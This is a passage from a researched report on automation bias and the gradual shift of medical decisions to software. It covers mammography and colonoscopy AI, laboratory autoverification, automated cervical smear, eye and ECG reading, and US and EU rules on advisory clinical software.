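| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | 10.1% and 13.2% | 90.2% and 87.2% | 80.4% and 84.0% |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | 8.4% and 8.9% | 91.9% and 91.4% | No change |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 9.1% and 8.7% | 91.4% and 91.6% | 87.3% and 85.3% |

Lehman and colleagues also compared how 107 radiologists performed with the software and without it. Their odds of detecting a cancer were 47% lower with the software, though the estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 3% to 71% lower). With that reduction, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78%. Differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the result, because each radiologist was compared with themselves, but they may have had reasons for using the software on some mammograms and not others.

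### Why the early promise did not carry over

Test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 from women who later developed cancer after a negative screening. With CAD, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. Across all readings, CAD added 58 cancer detections and 118 false recalls, about two false recalls for each additional detection.

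In the first study by Fenton and colleagues, about 5.5 women in every 1,000 had cancer. If the software changed radiologists' decisions as much as it did in the test, they would find about 0.54 more cancers and make about 69 more false recalls per 1,000 women. That is nearly 130 false recalls for each extra cancer found, close to the 156 that Fenton and colleagues estimated. The software could therefore look worthwhile in a test and poor in a clinic even if radiologists responded to it in the same way in both.

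They may also have responded differently. NIH reports that a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer the software marked, so alert fatigue is likely.

Radiologists could also be misled when the software left an area unmarked. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, told Ridley that radiologists should finish reading the mammogram before using the software, and should not drop a suspicion because the software had not marked the area. Radiologists who did drop such suspicions would miss cancers they would have found alone. That would fit the lower sensitivity among Lehman's 107 radiologists, and the eye-tracking experiment described earlier found a similar effect. However, Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, observe that researchers had largely overlooked how clinics used the software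 in practice. There is little evidence on how often radiologists read the mammogram first.

The mix of cancers that radiologists found did change. Ductal carcinoma in situ is abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and it often shows up as calcium deposits. In the test set, the software marked both calcium clusters at the sites of later cancers, but only 16 of the 41 dense patches. At the seven facilities in Fenton's first study, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after the software arrived, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues found the same pattern. Radiologists detected 1.2 in situ cancers per 1,000 with the software and 0.9 without it, a significant difference, and they found slightly fewer invasive cancers with the software.

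One explanation is that the marks drew radiologists' attention towards calcium deposits and away from other signs of cancer. Another possibility is that the software found more in situ cancers and had no effect on the rest. Experts disagreed about whether finding these cancers helped patients. Stephen Feig, a radiologist quoted by Ridley, said that most would progress to invasive disease, while Fenton replied that many might grow too slowly ever to cause harm.

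### Standard practice without better decisions

The software stayed at A1 on the scale from A0 to A4. A radiologist read every mammogram and made every recall decision, so no decisions were formally transferred to it. Any creep took the form of pre-emption, with the software's marks influencing which areas a radiologist examined closely and which they felt safe to pass over.

The tool could become part of ordinary practice without working well. According to Lehman and colleagues, it cost more than $400 million a year in the United States. In the clinics they followed, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with the software rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, by which time both of Fenton's studies had appeared. A clinic that stopped using the software would have lost a payment, and its radiologists might have worried about having to explain why they missed a cancer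 it would have marked.

Widespread use of a tool is therefore poor evidence that it improves decisions. (Newer AI software for mammography is a different product, and the MASAI trial gives better evidence about it than these studies do.)

Randomised trials before the software spread could have settled more of this. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women in England that tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers. The trial was not designed to show whether the software improved single reading, the usual arrangement in the United States.

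### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

The mammography studies mainly measured how radiologists performed with the software. Budzyń's team in Poland studied how endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, did without a tool they had become used to. During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

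Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

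The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the decline was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods, but the study was too small to support firm conclusions about these.

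Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't fully adjust for why each patient had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and endoscopists may have had less time for each patient. The researchers had no data on bowel inspection times, which might have shown whether endoscopists were hurrying.

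The results with AI make the decline harder to interpret. On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% the same endoscopists achieved before they had it. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so with similar patients and unchanged skill the rate should have been around 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection whether or not the software was on. Less careful searching could explain this, but so could a heavier workload or healthier patients.

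Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from these figures, which is that trials comparing days with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. This will happen if using AI on some days makes endoscopists worse on others, because the comparison group will then do worse than endoscopists who have never used AI. In this study, the detection rate with AI was three points higher than on AI-free days in the same period, but three points lower than before the software arrived.

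The rate fell most at the centres where it had started highest, dropping 12.1 points at one that began at 39.7%. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the larger declines. This tendency can't easily explain why the average fell, unless the first three months were unusually good across the centres as a whole. A longer record from before the software was installed, or data from a similar centre that never installed it, would have helped to test this.

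Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when working without AI. An earlier experiment found that endoscopists' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they used AI. If this is the explanation, the endoscopists could still find adenomas but were searching less actively, and the effect might disappear soon after they stopped using the software.

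In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who rely on the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. That could be a good use of their time while the software is running, but the study did not measure effort on either task. They recommend that endoscopists practise regularly with the software off, and that performance be recorded separately with and without it. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

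### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In colonoscopies without AI, detection improved among endoscopists who had started with high rates and stayed about the same among the others. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but points out that developers of the software were among the researchers. It also says, wrongly, that the Polish decline mainly affected less experienced endoscopists; all 19 were experienced.

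A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, gives a less reassuring reading of the Japanese data. Endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths, much as marks may have drawn radiologists towards calcium deposits. But distraction seems unlikely to have made experienced endoscopists miss half of all invasive cancers. The patients were not randomly assigned, and those examined without AI may have been at higher risk, even though the researchers tried to match the groups.

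The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result. The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped using it.

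In the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase than in the first, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting decline as large as the 31% found in the Polish study therefore looks unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. The studies also differed in that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of attention may have worn off. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians either, so they may never have relied on it enough for their own performance to suffer.

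Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or a design open to confounding. With the Japanese and Norwegian results alongside it, the evidence that experienced endoscopists lose skill remains weak. The effect on patients is even less certain. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths, and many of the additional adenomas it finds are very small.

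### Skills that trainees may never acquire

A trainee who always works with AI may never learn to find adenomas without it. Comparing a doctor's performance before and after AI arrives can reveal the loss of a skill, but not this failure to learn one, because the trainee has no earlier period of competent unaided work. Researchers have to compare people who trained with the tool against people who trained without it, and test both groups unaided.

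*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI. The comparison covered each endoscopist's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). Their recorded inspection times were about a minute longer, although many times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully.

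This is the opposite of what the theory of skill loss would predict, but a comparison of three endoscopists with three others can't establish much. The 6,000 patients make each endoscopist's detection rate fairly precise, but they don't show whether AI training produced the difference or the three who had it were simply more careful.

The seven less experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. They found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same in the last phase as in the first, so AI helped while it was on but had no clear lasting effect. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Colonoscopies in that phase took place, on average, about 17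 months later than those in the first, so growing experience could have hidden some harm from the tool.

| Study | Endoscopists | Detection without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% before exposure, 22.4% during it | Workload and patients changed at the same time |
| Okumura and colleagues | One centre, no novices | No decline over three years | Patients not randomly assigned |
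| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | AI had not helped them |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% before, 36.3% after | They were gaining experience throughout |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | 30.3% after ordinary training, 35.5% after AI training | Three people in each group |

Many more trials have tested trainees while they were using the tool. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials that compare trainees' colonoscopies with and without AI. These trials measure how much the software helps during the procedure, not what trainees have learned by the end of a course.

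The evidence on skills never acquired is therefore more limited than the evidence on skills lost, and it does not suggest harm. But the endoscopists in these studies learned from supervisors who could do the job unaided. Bainbridge was concerned about a later generation, whose teachers would also have relied on the machine, and no colonoscopy study has yet been able to observe such a generation.

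## Tasks that software now completes without a clinician

In the mammography and colonoscopy studies, a doctor still made every decision. For a few routine tasks, software now completes some cases without anyone checking them, which puts it at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Approval records, guidelines and trial reports show how this happened for laboratory results, cervical smears and photographs of the eye. Computers have also interpreted electrocardiograms for decades, but doctors are still supposed to check every reading.

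### Laboratory results

Hospital laboratories traditionally had a technologist check each result before releasing it to the doctor. The technologist judged whether the number was believable, since a clotted or mislabelled sample can produce a wrong one, and the doctor decided what it meant for the patient. With autoverification, software does the technologist's check. It immediately releases results that meet the laboratory's rules, and a technologist reviews the rest.

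The main reason for the change was the volume of testing. The Mayo Clinic's central clinical laboratory tests about 8,000 specimens a day and releases roughly one result per second, according to a talk by its co-director, Darci Block (Titus, 2022). Block said checking results by hand had become tedious enough to cause fatigue and errors. A technologist at the laboratory built its first version of the software in about 2000.

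The software first confirms that the analyser is working and has not reported a problem with the sample. It then applies three kinds of rule. A range check holds back any result outside set limits, a delta check compares the result with the patient's previous one, and a consistency check compares it with other results from the same sample.

HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, shows how the first two checks work. The laboratory in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* calculated that a change of more than 8.5% from the last result was too large to attribute to ordinary variation. Suppose a patient's HbA1c has risen from 7.0% to 7.7% since the last test. Many people with diabetes have a value of 7.7%, so it passes the range check. But it is 10% higher than before, so the change check holds it for a technologist. A result of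 7.5% would be 7% higher and would go straight to the doctor.

One consistency check in Mayo's software compares total bilirubin with direct bilirubin, which is part of the total. If the direct value is 1.4 and the total is 1.1, at least one of them must be wrong, even if neither would look unusual alone.

Laboratories usually introduced autoverification systems in stages. The laboratory in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* tested its rules on old records, then ran the software while technologists still reviewed every result, and only then let it release results alone. In the six months after the July 2017 launch, 79% of 83,699 samples passed autoverification. Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, tested their rules on 720 prepared cases and almost 3.2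 million real results.

The rule that ended human review is therefore local, and the laboratory's director approves it. Professional bodies publish guidance on autoverification. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang et al., 2019) covers design, testing and continuing support, and *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković et al., 2025) does the same for Croatia. A US accreditation body requires laboratories to validate the process at the start and after any change that could affect its logic.

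The share of work that software completes depends on whether a laboratory counts test results or tubes. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay*, software released 71.1% of test results, but only 21% of tubes needed no review by a technologist, because a tube avoids review only if all its tests pass. If a tube had five tests, each with an independent 71% chance of passing, all five would pass 18% of the time.

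Few errors have come to light, but laboratories often check only a small sample of the results they release. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, the software passed 75.2% of 57,488 specimens, and reviewers found no errors in 151 passed results from a trial run. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%, which would mean errors in about 860 of the 43,000 specimens that passed.

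Red blood cells sometimes burst in a sample and distort the results, so the software at Mayo's laboratory was supposed to hold affected tests. A new analyser reported the damage with a different message, which nobody had added to the rules, and the software stopped holding results for three tests. The laboratory discovered the fault by chance when, Titus reports, an observant technologist noticed it. Block said the laboratory should have run more real samples through the whole system before relying on it.

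The rules can also become looser over time. Mayo relaxed its limit on damaged samples for one liver test after experiments showed that the old limit was too strict. The share of samples it rejected fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which spared patients about 700 repeat blood tests in a year. But not every laboratory will do experiments first, and the temptation to relax the rules is constant. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* uses the pass rate as a measure of efficiency, and reports that an improved system raised it by 19% to 51% at 20 laboratories. A looser rule raises the pass rate whether or not the extra results are correct, so a laboratory that watched only the pass rate could gradually stop reviewing results that it had meant to keep checking.

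### Cervical smears

A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a specialist technician called a cytotechnologist searches for signs of cancer or precancer. Bengtsson and Malm explain in *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (2014) that a slide may hold a few hundred thousand cells, of which only a handful are abnormal. The technician examines about 1,000 microscope views to cover the slide, usually in five to ten minutes. Engineers have tried to automate this since the 1950s. The first machine, the Cytoanalyzer, misclassified clumps of blood cells and overlapping normal cells as cancer, and flagged something suspicious on every slide.

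AutoPap, made by the US company NeoPath, was the first system to get permission to clear Pap smear slides by itself. It was initially used to re-examine slides that people had already read, and FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record shows that the regulator approved it for this quality-control role in September 1995. A person then reviewed any slide it picked out.

NeoPath soon applied to have AutoPap read slides first. An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary review, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The company returned with a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and false positives than the practice at the time, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. The panel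 then voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, The Gray Sheet reported.

On 5 May 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap to identify up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review (*Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*). AutoPap also has to select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated high risk. In 2001, the FDA extended the approval to SurePath slides, which technicians prepare from cells suspended in liquid. AutoPap's maker, NeoPath, became part of TriPath, which the medical technology firm BD bought in 2006, and AutoPap became the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler.

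The best evidence on FocalPoint's errors comes from *MAVARIC*, a Manchester trial by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011). They had 48,271 slides read both manually and with help from FocalPoint or a rival system, and acted on whichever result was worse. FocalPoint set aside 22% of its slides as needing no review. Those slides contained 3.1% of the detected cases of moderate precancer or worse. About 1.5% of women in this part of the trial had such a condition. At these rates, FocalPoint would set aside 2,200 of every 10,000 slides, and those would include about five of the roughly 150 cases.

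Results were worse for the slides that still needed review, where the software showed the cytotechnologist the areas most likely to be abnormal. Across both systems, automated reading found 8% fewer of these serious cases than manual reading. Most misses occurred because people did not recognise abnormal cells that the software had shown them. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting automated reading, although they described the software's decisions to skip review as very reliable. In this trial, letting the software clear a slide alone looked safer than having a person review only the areas it selected.

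Laboratories also adjusted workloads to the machines. *Trends in Cervical Cytology Screening and Reporting Practices* (Crothers, Darragh and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of laboratories in the United States and elsewhere about their work in 2010. Of the 140 that answered a question on workload, 104 counted a slide as half a slide if a person had looked only at the areas the machine selected. That may be a fair estimate of the time this review takes, but it gives cytotechnologists little extra time to look further.

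Permission to skip review did not lead to widespread use. Only 32% of the laboratories in the survey used any kind of image-assisted screening. According to *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, the first widely adopted system for primary screening was the ThinPrep imager, which selects areas for a person to examine. Its successor, the AI system Genius, has FDA authorisation "to assist in review" of slide images. So the more popular product line has stayed advisory, although the FDA had allowed a competitor's system to do more in 1998.

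FocalPoint is still available in some form. According to an undated BD product page, laboratories can choose not to review up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides. A US device database lists one model as no longer in commercial distribution (AccessGUDID's *BD FocalPoint*) and a refurbished one as still on sale (AccessGUDID's *BD™ FocalPoint™ Slide Profiler Refurbished*). In March 2022, BD removed the European approval mark from the user manual. The task itself is also shrinking. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues, 2026) notes that many programmes now test first for human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer, and examine cells mainly when that test is positive.

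### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices any loss of sight. Screening programmes therefore photograph patients' eyes regularly to look for signs of this damage, known as diabetic retinopathy.

Scotland's diabetic retinopathy screening programme started in 2003 (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*). *Blindness and visual impairment due to retinal diseases* describes its original three levels of human grading: a trainee decided whether there was any retinopathy, a trained screener decided whether the patient might need treatment, and an ophthalmologist confirmed it. Software now typically does the first level, and junior and senior graders do the second and third (*Design, recruitment, and baseline characteristics of the LENS trial*). If the software finds no disease, the photographs need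 no further grading. If the photographs are too poor to grade, staff widen the pupils with eye drops and try again. If that fails, they arrange an examination in person.

The software was less accurate than the people it replaced. Philip and colleagues tested automated grading on 6,722 Scottish patients in 2007, and it detected 97.9% of those whose disease needed referral or closer observation, compared with 99.1% for manual grading. It also cleared only 67% of patients without retinopathy, while human graders cleared 95%. An economic comparison found that manual grading cost about £4,000 for each additional case it detected. A health service could reasonably decide to spend that money elsewhere, and doing so would accept errors more openly than letting a tired grader approve all of the software's results.

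IDx-DR, developed in the United States, was designed from the start to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the photographs. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it to detect retinopathy that is more than mild in adults with diabetes. Staff in a doctor's surgery photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. It gives no result if the pictures are too poor.

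Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, led the pivotal trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. Among the 819 patients whose results could be compared, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%). Altogether, 581 patients received a result advising them to return in a year, and 25 of them (4%) should have been referred instead. Some would probably not have had an eye examination otherwise, so a fair comparison has to include people who are never screened as well as those who see a specialist.

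Use of AI retinopathy screening grew slowly after authorisation. Wu and colleagues analysed US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found that it was one of only two uses of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims. That is very few for a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

At least one system also issues radiology reports by itself. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays that it classes as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. It identified 99% of the abnormal X-rays, but about one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal. That proportion would be lower among healthier patients, because most of the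 X-rays in this study were abnormal.

### The electrocardiogram

Software that prints a suggested diagnosis on an electrocardiogram is much older than IDx-DR, but guidance still calls for a physician to review its results. One reason to keep that review is that a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, can harm a patient. Doctors often treat the condition with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, and a patient who doesn't have it would take that risk without any benefit.

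In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-examined 2,298 electrocardiograms that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 of the 1,085 patients. The doctor who ordered the test failed to correct the mistake for 92 of these patients (24%). As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate drugs, including blood thinners and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. The false reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation for 43 patients.

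The Swedish study described earlier found a lower error rate in the software but a higher one among the doctors. Where the records included the doctor's own reading, the doctors had accepted 47% of the wrong diagnoses. They worked in primary care and read fewer electrocardiograms than hospital specialists do. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis in all nine. None of the 12 patients who wrongly received blood thinners had a major bleed on record, and five of them later got the right diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* suggests that the regional clinics that manage blood-thinning treatment could have a skilled reader check each electrocardiogram.

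In these cases, the computer in practice made the diagnosis, although the rules gave that job to the doctor. Review still helped, as doctors corrected about three-quarters of the false diagnoses in the first study and about half in the second. Both studies started from tracings that the computer had labelled as abnormal, so they can't show how often doctors missed a problem because the computer had missed it.

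### What the completed transfers have in common

For every task in the table except laboratory results, an official approval or a national programme sets the kind or share of cases that software may complete. The limits for laboratory results are local.

| Task | Cases the software completes | Cases a person still reviews | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Those that pass every rule, often 70% to 80% | Those that fail a rule | Results for three tests not held at Mayo when the sample was damaged |
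| Cervical smears (FocalPoint) | Up to 25% of slides | All other slides, including high-risk ones | 3.1% of detected serious cases were in slides set aside |
| Eye photographs in Scotland | Those with no sign of disease | Those with possible disease | About 2% of patients needing referral or observation missed in a test |
| Eye photographs (IDx-DR) | Screening results from usable photographs | Patients referred to a specialist | 25 of 198 patients with disease missed in the trial |
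| Electrocardiograms | None, officially | All of them | Doctors left 24% to 47% of false atrial fibrillation diagnoses uncorrected |

Each task that software has taken over from clinicians involves a narrow question, such as whether a photograph shows retinopathy. But an electrocardiogram can show dozens of conditions, sometimes several at once, and their importance depends on the patient's symptoms. A program that is excellent at recognising a normal rhythm could still be poor at recognising a rare one. In the Swedish study, about 7% of the computer's reports of atrial fibrillation were wrong, compared with 34% of its reports of atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

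Developers also had a reference standard, meaning an accepted way to establish the right answer. The IDx-DR trial had an expert reading centre, and the Manchester trial had biopsies and manual readings. These standards made it possible to measure errors before, or at least after, people stopped checking. For electrocardiograms, experts can usually settle a disputed rhythm, but few people have measured errors across the full range of diagnoses, which is more of an obstacle than the lack of a standard. A Japanese task force, in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, found no reliable large-scale figures on how often automated diagnoses are inappropriate in practice.

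The software could pass doubtful cases to a person, so it had to recognise difficult slides but did not have to be good at reading them. This is also why software has taken over only part of the work. FocalPoint reads every slide but makes the final decision on at most a quarter. Electrocardiograph software could in principle work the same way, by releasing clearly normal tracings and sending the others to a cardiologist.

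Most of these systems make the final decision only when they find nothing wrong. A false alarm goes to a person, who can correct it, but a patient whose disease the software misses hears nothing about it until the next screening. Patients are unlikely to complain about a reassuring result, and no one examines the slide again, so ordinary records show few of the misses. Kitchener and colleagues could count FocalPoint's misses only because people had also read the slides it set aside. They suggest keeping some form of quick manual review, which would let a programme continue to measure misses but would reduce the savings.

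Finally, someone explicitly permitted the transfer, with limits. This permission may be more a result of the other conditions than a separate cause, since regulators and laboratory directors are more willing to approve a narrow task whose errors have been measured. Four completed transfers and one comparison are too few to tell which condition matters most.

### Creep or planned transfer

AutoPap is the closest example here of an advisory tool coming to make decisions. In less than three years it went from checking people's work to replacing some of it, and each approval made the next easier to request. But the steps were public, and the first request failed. The FDA's advisers did not accept the machine's good performance as a second reader as evidence that it could read first, and they asked for a trial of the new role. The earlier AI Consult example showed the need for this safeguard against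 creep.

Autoverification and the Scottish programme were also planned transfers. In both, an institution moved a defined step from its staff to software after comparing the two. The FDA authorised IDx-DR from the beginning to give a screening result by itself, so it hardly counts as an adviser that became a decision-maker. Utah later gave software similarly explicit permission to renew prescriptions.

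Electrocardiograms are the clearest case of creep, and the only task in which the formal rule never changed. Nobody decided that computers should diagnose atrial fibrillation alone, but in practice they did so whenever a doctor left a false reading uncorrected, and only retrospective studies showed how often this happened. On this evidence, official permission is a poor guide to where creep has occurred. Permission can even reduce the risk, because a regulator usually asks for software's error rate before letting it act alone.

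Planned transfers of tasks to software can still change gradually afterwards, as the laboratories' rules can. The system in use then no longer quite matches the one that was approved.

### Tools that stayed advisers or disappeared

These histories can't show how likely an advisory tool is to end up making the decision, because they cover only tasks where that happened. Systems that failed are easier to overlook. Bengtsson and Malm describe at least eight systems for reading smears, developed between the 1950s and the 1980s, that never reached the market. Some raised too many false alarms, and others were about as accurate as people but cost too much. The Japanese system CYBEST went through four generations of prototypes in 15 years and had promising field trials, but it never became a product.

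Other tools reached the market but remained advisory. The FDA approved mammography software in the same year that it allowed AutoPap to clear slides. The mammography software became much more widely used, but radiologists still read every image. Accuracy alone can't explain why AutoPap was given more authority, since most laboratories had little interest in using it.

A fairer test would follow every advisory tool that a regulator approved in a given period. US records allow a very small version of this test for machines that read smears. In the autumn of 1995, the FDA approved two machines, AutoPap and PAPNET, for rechecking slides that people had already read. PAPNET picked out the most abnormal-looking cells on each slide and showed pictures of them to a cytotechnologist, who made the decision. Few laboratories bought it because it was expensive and improved detection only slightly. According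 to FDA records, its approval ended in 2009, and it never gained permission to clear a slide.

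## The legal line between advice and decision, and prescription renewal in Utah

AutoPap's maker had to ask the FDA before the machine could clear a slide by itself. The FDA never reviews many programs that advise clinicians, because US law does not count them as medical devices if a clinician can check the advice and make the decision. Utah has gone further by setting aside some of its own rules so that software can renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it.

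### The US exemption for advisory software

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
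4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion rules out programs that mark medical images or read electrocardiograms, and the third rules out software that advises patients directly. The fourth matters most for automation creep. For example, a program might recommend a lower dose because a patient's kidneys have deteriorated. The doctor can check the blood result and the guideline if the program shows them, but otherwise has to trust the new dose.

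This test depends on what the developer built the software to do, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation unread does not turn an exempt program into a device. The law therefore covers software that is formally given the decision, but may not cover software that doctors let decide in practice. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, for instance, students could check a drug reference but still followed most of the false alarms.

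### What the FDA changed in 2026

In its 2022 guidance on the four criteria, the FDA interpreted the third one narrowly. Software that gave a doctor a list of reasonable options could be exempt, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment could not, because the agency expected automation bias to be stronger when a program offers one answer instead of several. It also expected the bias to grow when a decision is urgent and the clinician has less time to consider other information, so an alarm for sepsis still counted as a device.

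The January 2026 revision relaxed the rule on single answers. Software may now recommend just one option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion. The FDA does not intend to apply device requirements to such software, but Congress has not changed the legal definition of a device. The agency still recognises the risk of over-reliance, especially in urgent decisions.

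The change is easy to defend for some decisions. If guidelines support only one antibiotic for a patient, requiring the developer to supply a list would add worse choices. The evidence that lists protect doctors is also weak. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated a language model's wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list of five than when it appeared alone. But in their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias when an aid recommends an action than when it only supports the analysis.

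After the revision, protection against over-reliance depends mostly on the fourth criterion. An explanation can help clinicians check a recommendation, but only if they are given time to do so.

### Oversight in Europe and the question of a licence

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including many medical devices that use AI, instead of relying on an exemption of this kind. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or overriding an output or stopping the system. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

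The Act names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, particularly when it gives recommendations for a human decision. This requirement covers advisory tools, which the American exemption largely leaves unregulated. But awareness is a modest safeguard, since the physicians in the ChatGPT trial followed its errors despite their training.

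The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

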